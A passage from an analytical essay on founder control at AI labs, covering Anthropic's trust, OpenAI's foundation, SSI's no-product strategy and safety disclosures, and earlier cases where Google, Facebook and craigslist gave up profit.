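A small stake also means that each founder would lose little money by waiting. If a delay cost Anthropic $2 billion, a founder with 1.4 per cent would lose about $28 million from a holding worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who had given away 80 per cent of those shares would lose less than $6 million. The structure does not reduce any desire the founders may have to be first.

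### How independent is the trust?

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She therefore hears in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint, although Zinner describes only a right to notice, not a veto.

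The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier thinks this could preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". It is hard to be more definite because nobody has seen how the trustees act in an open dispute with the founders over a release.

The current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. All four are experienced, but none has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can probably judge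 whether a chief executive is being honest with them. They would have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is safe, and much of the evidence would come from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have a limited vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. If he is right, the trust's check on the founders is strongest when the staff share the trustees' concerns, and weaker when the staff have more confidence in their leaders than in the trustees, as OpenAI's employees had more confidence in Altman than in the directors in 2023.

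Until late October 2026, outsiders couldn't properly examine the terms of Anthropic's trust. Bilanz described them as undisclosed, and loops had to guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus a few days later. A lab can keep such an agreement to itself as long as it stays private.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also separates votes from ownership, but it gives the voting power to a nonprofit instead of a founder. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Investors hold most of the remaining value but can't elect a director against the foundation's wishes, so they have no more formal power to force a release than Anthropic's investors.

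At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then co-founder and chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether it is safe enough to release. A safety committee within the nonprofit foundation can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Altman can therefore delay a release on his own authority, but he can't guarantee one. He could also lose his job, since the foundation can replace the directors who employ him.

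In principle, this arrangement is better for someone who fears a reckless founder more than impatient investors. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board without a vote. Aprill adds that outsiders can't easily judge how well the company governs itself, because it doesn't have to publish much.

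### Private labs

Much less is known about labs that have never filed a prospectus. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and press reports that year said her vote on its board outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than another.

A director who can outvote the rest of the board can exercise control faster than a founder who relies on supervoting shares. Zuckerberg would have to replace a board that defied him, or threaten to, whereas she would win at the meeting itself. But her control lasts only as long as she is a director, so other people could end it if they held most of the shareholder votes and had the power to remove her. To be secure, she also needs either a majority of the shareholder votes or a charter that reserves the board seat for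 her.

SSI has not published its voting terms. Its founders may hold supervoting shares or enough ordinary shares for a majority, or they may depend on the goodwill of investors who could outvote them. People infer that Sutskever is in control because he founded the company, runs it, and has raised billions without offering a product. That is a reasonable guess, but investors who believed in him might accept the same plan even if they could dismiss him.

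Even SSI's charter might not show whether its founder has control. According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required some decisions to have the support of either 61 per cent of the directors or one particular director, and a private agreement listed those decisions. Venture investors also often negotiate a right to veto a sale or a new issue of shares. SSI, the usual example of founder control, therefore can't yet meet the condition that the founder demonstrably had control at the time.

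### Duties to other shareholders

In Delaware, controlling shareholders owe duties to the company and its other shareholders, but they may generally vote in their own interest and refuse to sell their shares. The law is much stricter when they stand on both sides of a deal, for example when a founder sells another of his businesses to the company he controls. If the other shareholders sue, the founder may have to prove that both the price and the negotiations were fair, a test lawyers call entire fairness.

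A law Delaware passed in March 2025 made this easier for founders. Under a 2024 court ruling, a founder needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes to avoid the fairness test in any deal of this kind. Now either approval is enough, unless the founder is buying out the other shareholders to take the company private, which still requires both. The same law introduced the one-third minimum in Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder. It also protects controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

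These rules have little to do with an ordinary safety delay. If Zuckerberg held back a Meta model, he would lose money in the same proportion as other shareholders and gain nothing from the company in return. A court would probably treat the delay as a business decision, as it would a reckless release, so the duties don't push a controlling founder towards caution either. They would matter if a founder withheld a model from his company's customers and then licensed it cheaply to another company that he owned.

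A founder who dismisses directors to get his way takes a slightly greater risk. Eddie Lampert, the controlling shareholder of the retailer Sears Hometown, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a liquidation plan. In 2024 a Delaware court held that a controlling shareholder who uses his votes this way must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. It accepted Lampert's intervention because he honestly believed the plan would destroy value. A founder could make a similar argument for removing directors to prevent a dangerous release, if he thought an accident would ruin the company, or for removing cautious directors, if he thought delay would ruin it.

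None of this necessarily applies to SpaceX, which moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. When it bought xAI in early 2026, Musk was on both sides of the deal. Texas law lets a listed company bar shareholders from suing on its behalf unless they own a set percentage of its shares, which can be as high as 3 per cent. Very few investors could own that much of a company as valuable as SpaceX.

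### What public benefit status adds

An ordinary company's directors take a legal risk if they openly put other people ahead of shareholders, as a Delaware court's 2010 ruling against craigslist's founders showed. Most of this risk disappears in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could say openly that a delay will cost shareholders money and is worth it.

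The law requires directors to balance the three interests but doesn't set weights, so they don't have to choose the delay. It protects a decision that is informed and free of conflicts of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it. Directors who released a risky model to keep up with competitors could also claim to have balanced the interests, perhaps by arguing that falling behind would leave less responsible companies in the lead.

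Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a private company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Someone harmed by a Claude model might have other legal claims, but couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Investors have a stronger reason to object to a costly delay than to a profitable release.

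Public benefit status is also fairly easy to drop. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to drop it the way it makes most charter changes, with a proposal from the board and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the company has set a higher threshold. At Anthropic, either group could block the change, the trust's directors by refusing to propose it and the founders by voting it down. A single founder who controls both the board and the votes could make the change alone. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up the status by May 2024.

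## What has Safe Superintelligence done with its freedom from products?

Anthropic's founders protect themselves from investors with a special share. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has relied more simply on having nothing to sell, so it has no customers or sales targets. Capital Brief described SSI in 2024 as a traditional for-profit business, without OpenAI's complex structure. SSI's founders may also have extra votes, but the company has never published its voting terms.

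### The promises of 2024

Sutskever made his strictest promise when SSI launched in June 2024, telling Bloomberg that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company "will not do anything else up until then". This would spare SSI the work of running a large product and keep it out of a "competitive rat race", according to *Ex-OpenAI star Sutskever shoots for superintelligent AI with new company* (2024).

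GZERO Media reported that Sutskever used "safe" to mean something like nuclear safety, rather than the "trust and safety" work of internet companies, which is mostly content moderation. The comparison is demanding because the operator of a nuclear plant has to satisfy an outside regulator before starting a reactor. SSI is not known to have given anyone outside the company a similar role.

The launch text on Safe Superintelligence's website contains a looser promise. SSI intends to make its systems more capable as quickly as it can, provided that safety "always remains ahead". This would slow SSI down only if capabilities were about to overtake safety, and SSI didn't say how it would measure the gap or who would judge it. Employees could therefore disagree about whether the promise required them to slow down. If a training run produced a model that was much better at research than anyone expected,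 one employee could argue that safety was still ahead because the team could monitor the model, and another that it had fallen behind because nobody could explain how the model worked.

Daniel Gross, SSI's first chief executive, told Reuters in September 2024 that SSI wanted investors who supported its plan to spend "a couple of years" on research and development before selling anything, as Business Day (2024) reported. Taken literally, that meant a product in about the autumn of 2026. Sutskever had promised, without giving a date, that SSI would sell nothing before it built a superintelligence. SSI could keep both promises only by building one in about two years, but in November 2025 Sutskever said that a system able to learn as well as a person, and so become superhuman, was probably 5 to 20 years away.

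Gross's remark makes SSI a weaker example of founder control. If investors agreed at the start to wait a couple of years for a product, Sutskever did not need voting power to delay one until the autumn of 2026.

### A sixfold rise in value

SSI announced in September 2024, when it had ten employees, that it had raised its first $1 billion. The company wouldn't give its valuation, but people close to the deal put it at $5 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever's New Safety-Focused AI Startup SSI Raises $1 billion*. The investors paid entirely in cash rather than cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024), so the money didn't tie SSI to one supplier of compute. The investors included NFDG, a partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman.

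SSI was soon in talks at a much higher valuation. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported that the company had made clear that investors shouldn't expect quick windfalls. In April 2025, SSI raised another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

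SSI's value had risen more than sixfold in seven months, although it had not released a product. Its silence does not seem to have cost it money. Investors had no sales to judge the company by, and many were probably betting on Sutskever's record as a researcher.

The two rounds also left SSI's founders and staff with most of the company. If both valuations include the new money, SSI sold 20 per cent of itself in the first round and about 6 per cent in the second, leaving them with about three-quarters. Outsiders don't know how they divided that stake or how many votes each share carries.

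### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever later said that Meta made the offer while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he said no but Gross "in some sense said yes". Gross left SSI on June 29. Meta hired both him and Friedman, according to reports cited by CTech. Sutskever said Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta, and that the move gave him "near-term liquidity".

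SSI's *Updates* (2025) reproduces a message to staff and investors in which Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive and Daniel Levy was president. He said SSI was flattered by would-be buyers' interest but wanted to see its work through. He added, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

Sutskever's clearest known sacrifice at SSI was turning down Meta's offer to buy the company. A sale would have made him very rich at once, but it would also have put his research inside a company that sells products and answers to Mark Zuckerberg. He may simply have expected SSI to be worth more on its own. Staying independent is useful for holding back a dangerous system later, but the refusal itself didn't involve holding one back.

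We also don't know whether investors could have forced a sale. Sutskever's "I said no" suggests the decision was his, but investors who had just paid a high price for a stake in his research may have agreed with him.

### Sutskever's case for and against the straight shot

Sutskever has explained his plan most fully in *Ilya Sutskever*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates the conversation to November 25, 2025, so Sutskever already had doubts eight months before Nvidia's investment and the reports of impatient investors.

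He still saw a lot of merit in the plan. He said a company in the market has to join the rat race, which forces it into difficult trade-offs. An obvious example, though not one he gave, is whether to spend another month on safety tests when a competitor is about to release a similar model. He said SSI could insulate itself, concentrate on research and come out only when it was ready.

He then gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The first was practical, since superintelligence might take a long time to build. The second was that having the best and most powerful AI out in the world does some good, because people can see it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do can't compare with watching an AI do it.

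A release for the first reason would be a response to pressure over time and money, much as an impatient investor would want, while a release for the second would be an attempt to make AI safer. If SSI launched an early product, an outsider would have trouble telling which reason was behind it. Sutskever's earlier remarks would be weak evidence that the motive was safety, since he gave that reason before investors were reported to be pressing him.

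Patel pressed Sutskever on the safety reason, arguing that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever replied that any plan would include gradual release, even the straight shot, and that the only question was what to release first. He compared the superintelligence he imagines to a very bright 15-year-old who is eager to work but still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would include a period of trial and error.

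This answers only part of Patel's objection. People would have time to get used to the system, but SSI would already have designed it in private, without the years of public use that expose design mistakes. A system that keeps learning is also harder to test, because a safety test before release covers only what the model can do at the time. Patel pointed out that if copies of the model worked in many different jobs and pooled what they learned, the combined model could become superintelligent after release.

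Later in the interview Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the past year. He now put more weight on deploying AI gradually and before the most powerful systems arrive, and said this might affect SSI's plans. He argued that hardly anyone can imagine such systems, and most people who work on AI can't either, because today's models still make silly mistakes. He predicted that once AI begins to feel powerful, AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors will work together on it, and governments and the public will want to act.

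If he is right, a lab that hides its best work may delay other people's caution. But a release could also help rivals catch up. Sutskever said that when one company made an advance in the past, others scrambled to build something similar. He expects much the same if a lab finds a better way to build AI, because competitors would know that something different was possible, even without knowing how the lab had done it. It's unclear which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on how much a release reveals about the method.

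Having no product also lets SSI keep its compute and staff on research, a benefit unrelated to safety. Sutskever said that other labs use much of their compute to run models for customers, and need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on their products, so the gap between what they and SSI have left for research is much smaller than it looks. Patel replied that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that other labs split their research compute among many more projects, and that what matters is how a lab uses it. A founder who cared nothing about safety could choose the straight shot for the research benefit alone.

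When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was concentrating on research for now and the answer would "reveal itself".

### Nvidia's investment

In July 2026 SSI stopped presenting itself as a lab with enough compute. NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform, which would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI said the increase would take 12 months. Before the announcement, SSI had mainly used Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

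This is consistent with what Sutskever had told Patel, that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas but that much more would help a company build the best possible system. SSI evidently thought it had now proved them. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote on X, as Dina reported. Eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe", the announcement still called SSI a straight-shot lab.

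Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg reported $5 billion, according to Verdict. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already invested in Safe Superintelligence by April 2025, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

Published totals for SSI's funding differ widely, partly because the company has announced so little.

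| Date | Amount | Valuation | What SSI has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | The amount |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Not announced, but Sutskever later gave a total of $3 billion and the same valuation |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, as Bloomberg reported | Not disclosed | That Nvidia invested |

SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the data company PitchBook counts more than $7 billion in funding for SSI. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, says this figure predates the Nvidia deal. The known rounds before the deal add up to only $3 billion. SSI may have raised another $4 billion after November 2025 without announcing it, or PitchBook may have counted money that never arrived. With Nvidia's reported $5 billion, the total would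 be about $8 billion based on the known rounds, or about $12 billion based on PitchBook's count.

### The launch that investors expected

Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides invests in SSI, said on a podcast in early August 2026 that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the model or the lab, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). The AI commentator Andrew Curran repeated an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends.

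Globes reported the next day that the launch could come by early the following week. The newspaper described a model that could update its own weights while reading a document, and cited estimates that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Some experts expected such a model to be safer, but others disagreed, and the newspaper warned that it was not at all certain SSI had built a safer AI.

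SSI itself had not announced a launch date, and it doesn't appear to have launched a model by early December 2026. Baker may have misunderstood the plan, Casado may have been testing another company's model, or SSI may have found a fault that needed months of work. SSI may also have finished a model, decided it was too dangerous and withheld it while investors were asking for a product. That would be the best evidence so far in favor of founder control, but nobody who would know has said that it happened.

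### Has SSI held anything back?

SSI's record before August 2026 doesn't pass the five-part test of control, cost, motive, pressure and duration. SSI is not known to have had a system Sutskever could have withheld, or to have given up a training run it could have started.

The evidence on pressure is also weak. Investors had accepted a couple of years without a product, and they valued the company far more highly in 2025 than in 2024. Rivals kept releasing better models, which would have made a mediocre one harder to sell but didn't stop SSI from continuing its research. The first reports of impatience came in August 2026, almost exactly when Gross's two years were due to end.

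With Sutskever leading it, SSI could probably have sold a product in 2025, and it gave up whatever revenue that would have brought in. But building the product would have taken people and compute away from the research, so waiting may also have been the better business decision.

SSI's silence alone is equally consistent with caution, a wish to keep ideas from competitors, and having nothing ready. Sutskever gave some support to the second explanation when Patel asked him how a model might learn more like a person. He said he had many opinions about it but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

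SSI's own statements favour the third, at least for the period up to the summer of 2026. In November 2025 Sutskever said the company had some promising ideas and was investigating whether they were right. In July 2026 it said its research had only now become worth scaling. Researchers who had a dangerous system would be unlikely to describe their work this way unless they wanted to hide the system.

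### No published safety tests

SSI has said very little about how it would recognise danger. In December 2025 its website had no safety framework, a document that sets out which tests a lab will run and which results would make it stop or add protections. The notices on its updates page were about funding and Gross's departure. After the Nvidia deal, the technology website i-SCOOP noted that SSI had published no model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and test results), no reports from outsiders who had tried to break its systems, and no third-party evaluations. It added that insulating a lab from commercial pressure also insulates it from public scrutiny. SSI does not appear to have published any of these documents since.

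It is fair to criticise SSI for not publishing a safety framework, because a lab can write one before it builds anything. It would be unfair to criticise it for not publishing a model card, since it hasn't released a model. SSI promised in 2024 that safety would remain ahead of capabilities, so it presumably has some idea of how to tell when that is no longer true.

The need to protect its ideas doesn't fully explain the lack of outside testing either. Nvidia said it invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. So SSI can show its work to outsiders when it needs something from them, and it could let in independent safety testers on similar terms. Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, and nothing in the announcement suggests it checked for danger to the public. SSI may have arranged private safety tests it hasn't mentioned, but outsiders can't give it credit for tests they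 don't know about.

### What SSI could say in reply

SSI's defenders could say that the test relies on the wrong kind of evidence. A lab should escape commercial pressure before it has a dangerous system, because once it has one, it may also have thousands of employees, impatient customers and a plan that depends on the next release. SSI had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion and only about 50 by August 2026. If it ever has to stop, it will have far fewer people to disappoint than OpenAI or Anthropic would. On this view, Sutskever has spent two years making a future delay easier, and nobody should expect to see that delay yet.

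They could add that SSI's silence has slowed the race a little. Every impressive release encourages rivals to copy it, and SSI hasn't given them anything to copy. Sutskever also turned down the company that would have been quickest to turn his work into products. When he came to think that secrecy might be bad for safety, he said so in public, even though the straight shot made his company distinctive.

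This is a good reply. It explains why SSI might behave well in future even though it has not yet held anything back, and it fits what Sutskever has said since the launch. But a lab with no customers to make a delay difficult can also train the most powerful system it can afford without anyone outside noticing.

The reply was also stronger before July 2026. A small lab testing ideas on modest amounts of compute can reasonably say it has little to be cautious about. SSI now plans to use ten times as much compute, with methods its rivals don't have and outsiders haven't examined. It could publish which test results would make it stop a training run, and name someone outside the company to check them, without revealing how its models learn.

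## Have controlling founders of technology firms given up profit to avoid harm?

As far as outsiders know, SSI has never had a finished system to hold back. The decisions of the founders of Google, Facebook, craigslist and WhatsApp are easier to judge because they had popular products and chances to earn more from them. Of the strongest candidates outside frontier AI, only Google's 2010 decision to stop censoring search in China comes close to meeting all five conditions for founder restraint.

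| Decision | Founder control | Cost | Motive | Pressure against it | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google stops censoring search in China, 2010 | Yes, and the founders used it | Small at first | Partly risk to users | Strong | Yes, but Google planned a return |
| Google won't sell general facial recognition, 2018 | Yes, but no sign that the founders used it | Unknown | Risk of abuse | Some | Mostly |
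| Google renounces AI weapons, 2018 | Yes, but no sign that the founders used it | Uncertain | Ethics and staff protests | Some | No |
| Facebook shows fewer viral videos, 2017–18 | Yes | Little or none | Mixed | Weak | Unclear |
| Facebook shuts down face recognition, 2021 | Yes | Small | Partly lawsuits | Weak | In part |
| craigslist keeps most adverts free | Yes | Large | Public service | Strong | Yes |
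| WhatsApp refuses advertising | Until the 2014 sale | Probably large | Privacy and taste | Strong after the sale | No |

### Google and Chinese censorship

Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006. Hackers in China later attacked the company, apparently to read the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. On January 12, 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring results and accepted that it might have to close its Chinese site and offices, according to the statement reprinted in Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010). In March it began sending mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. But it kept its researchers and a sales team in China, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010).

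Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 58 per cent of Google's votes, while Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, had less than 10 per cent, the Associated Press reported in *Google Founders Likely Force Behind China Stand*. Schmidt wanted Google to stay in China. Brin overruled him and other senior executives, according to *What Google in China shows* (Smalera, 2010). *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) cites the journalist Ken Auletta, who wrote that Page sided with Brin and usually broke the tie when the other two disagreed. Auletta thought the decision helped persuade Schmidt to step down a year later.

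This is good evidence that founder control mattered. Google's hired chief executive favoured the profitable course, but the founders had the votes to overrule him. Without their control, Google would probably have gone on censoring.

The immediate cost to Google was small. Analysts expected its 2010 revenue in China to be $250 million to $600 million, at most 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. ClickZ's *What's at Stake With Google's Threat to Withdraw From China* reported that Google's chief legal officer called the Chinese revenue "truly immaterial". Google gave up more in future growth. In July 2010 Enders Analysis' *Google.cn shutdown could cost $2-4bn to 2015* estimated the lost revenue at $2 billion to $4 billion over 2010–15.

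Investors seem to have feared a larger loss. By mid-March Google's shares had fallen 5 per cent since the announcement and those of Baidu, its main Chinese competitor, had risen 50 per cent, according to Fortune's *Who wins when Google leaves China* (2010). Google was worth about $177 billion, so the fall came to roughly $9 billion, though other news may have caused part of it. One money manager complained that Google had given up the largest growth market in the world. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, said on television that Google should have followed local law and taken full advantage of the market.

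Google was protecting itself as well as its users. Brin, whose family left the Soviet Union when he was six, objected to the surveillance of dissidents, but the hackers had also stolen some of Google's code. He called the attack "the straw that broke the camel's back" in a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in the Benton Institute's *Brin Drove Google's Pullback*.

Page and Brin already had supervoting shares when Google agreed to censor its results in China in 2006. Human rights groups and some shareholders spent the next four years urging it to leave. When shareholders proposed that Google defy Chinese censorship, Brin abstained and Page voted no. The founders used their control to keep censoring, or at least allowed it, against the wishes of some of the investors their control was supposed to protect them from. Their control helped end the censorship only after the attack in 2010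 changed their minds.

### The return that the founders didn't stop

Google started building another censored search engine for China in 2016, code-named Dragonfly. Page was then chief executive of Alphabet, Google's new parent company, and Brin was its president. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google itself, wanted to return to China. Fortune's *Google’s Plans to Create Censor-Friendly Products for China* (2018) described the project as a sign of how much Pichai's outlook differed from the founders'.

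About 300 of Google's 88,000 employees worked on Dragonfly, a planned search engine, according to *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018). It would have hidden results about human rights and peaceful protest, linked searches to users' phone numbers, and shared users' search histories with a Chinese partner company. Google's head of search hoped to launch it between January and April 2019.

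The Intercept's *Google Executives Misled Staff in Meeting on China Censorship* (2018) reports that Brin told a staff meeting he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it in August 2018. Some of Gallagher's sources suggested that executives may have deliberately kept it from him because of his views on censorship. If so, a founder with the votes to stop the project could not use them for about two years. After learning of the project, Brin didn't publicly condemn it, and he told the same meeting that it involved "certain trade-offs".

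Google's own privacy staff did more to stop Dragonfly. The project's engineers had been using search queries from a Chinese web directory that Google owned, without telling the privacy team. When the team found out, it confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other work, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*. Leaks and a public backlash also played a part. In July 2019 a Google vice president told the US Senate that the company had "terminated" the project, according to *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), published by the senator's office. Asked whether that ruled out a censored app in future, Google said only that it had no plans for one, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The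 US Senate The Company Has “Terminated*.

Google has not brought censored search back to China since 2010, but the founders' votes explain only the original decision to end it. Pichai's plan to bring it back failed because employees objected and journalists found out, and Page and Brin may have played no part in that. Founders who leave management to others can keep a majority of votes for decades and still not hear about a decision they would have wanted to block.

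### Google's two promises about AI

In December 2018 Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technology and policy questions. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, pointed out that some other companies were less careful, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Cloud Unit Won't Sell a Type of Facial Recognition Tech*. Amazon and Microsoft, Google's larger rivals in cloud computing, were already selling such tools. Google largely kept this promise for years, although in 2019 it began offering approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities.

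Google's decision not to offer facial recognition technology looks like restraint, but nobody has shown that Page or Brin had anything to do with it. The forgone profit is also hard to estimate, because Google had not yet started the business. Microsoft, which had no controlling founder, was asking governments to regulate facial recognition that same month, according to NDTV's *Google to Not Offer Controversial Face Recognition Technology*. Google went further, since Microsoft kept selling the technology in the meantime.

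Google's promise on weapons was broader, but the company later dropped it. In early 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI analysed images from American military drones. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June Pichai published AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, these ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

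Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025, according to Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025). In a blog post defending the change, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead (Fortune, 2025). Google had already been moving back towards the Pentagon, the subject of a 2021 Wired report cited in Senator Markey's office's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*. The letter criticised the new principles as vague.

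Google's pledge is a poor example of founders protecting a safety commitment from competition. Staff pressure produced it, and Google dropped it when competition intensified, although Page and Brin still had the votes to keep it. They may have agreed with dropping it. There is a respectable argument that a democracy's armed forces should have good AI, and anyone who accepts it won't consider the reversal a moral failure.

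### Facebook's 50 million hours

Facebook made its best-known sacrifice in the winter of 2017–18. On January 31, 2018, it announced that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day (Facebook 2018). Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted Facebook to be good for people's well-being and for society, not just fun.

Facebook lost the 50 million hours before Zuckerberg announced the News Feed overhaul on January 11, though people often attribute the fall to that overhaul, which favoured posts from friends and family. Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017, and Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* noted that usage fell before the announcement.

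The reduction of 50 million hours a day was also smaller than it sounds. It was about 5 per cent of the time people spent on the site, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), and the number of daily users rose over the same period to 1.4 billion. The reduction averaged about two minutes a day per user.

Facebook's shares fell by more than 4 per cent the day after the January 11 announcement, and by a similar amount when it published its quarterly results on January 31. The shares recovered from the second fall that evening, after executives had spoken to analysts. Business Recorder reported that revenue for the quarter had risen 47 per cent to nearly $13 billion. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that people who engaged with more of their friends' posts gave the company more chances to make money. One analyst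 told Reuters that investors probably liked the trade of fewer hours for better engagement and better-targeted adverts.

Zuckerberg may well have cared about users' well-being, and his voting control meant that a one-day fall in the share price couldn't threaten his job. But a hired chief executive could have defended this change to shareholders without mentioning well-being. It is also doubtful that the later feed changes reduced harm, since Facebook's own researchers came to believe that those changes rewarded outrage.

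### Facebook and face recognition

In November 2021 Facebook, which had just renamed itself Meta, said it would shut down its system for recognising people in photos and videos and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. Earlier that year a judge had approved the company's $650 million settlement with users in Illinois, where state law requires companies to get consent before collecting such data.

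Meta dropped the feature after paying $650 million over it, so it was at least partly managing its legal costs. Texas later sued over the same technology, and Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. The feature mostly helped people tag their friends, and Meta doesn't appear to have lost much revenue by removing it.

In October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam adverts that used celebrities' faces and to help people who had lost access to their accounts. This suggests that Meta had only paused its use of the technology, but not that the shutdown was insincere, because both uses can protect users and are much narrower than scanning every photo. Zuckerberg's control made little difference, because a company with ordinary shareholders would have had the same legal reasons to stop.

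### craigslist turns down the money

Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and Jim Buckmaster, its chief executive, gave up more profit, and for longer, than anyone at Google or Facebook. Newmark started the company in 1995 as an email list of events in San Francisco, and he and Buckmaster let people post nearly all adverts free. By 2010 Craigslist was the most-used classified advertising site in the United States. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job adverts in some cities and apartment listings in New York. When an analyst at an investment conference asked Buckmaster how he planned to maximise revenue, he answered that it was "not part of the equation", according to MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... Stunning Wall Street, Shunning Profits*.

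Newmark and Buckmaster controlled craigslist but were under pressure to charge for more of it. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, demanded this from 2002, and when they resisted he offered his shares to other companies. eBay, the auction site, bought his 28.4 per cent in 2004 for $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. Newmark was left with 42.6 per cent of the company and Buckmaster with 29 per cent, and they stayed in charge by agreeing to vote each other onto the board.

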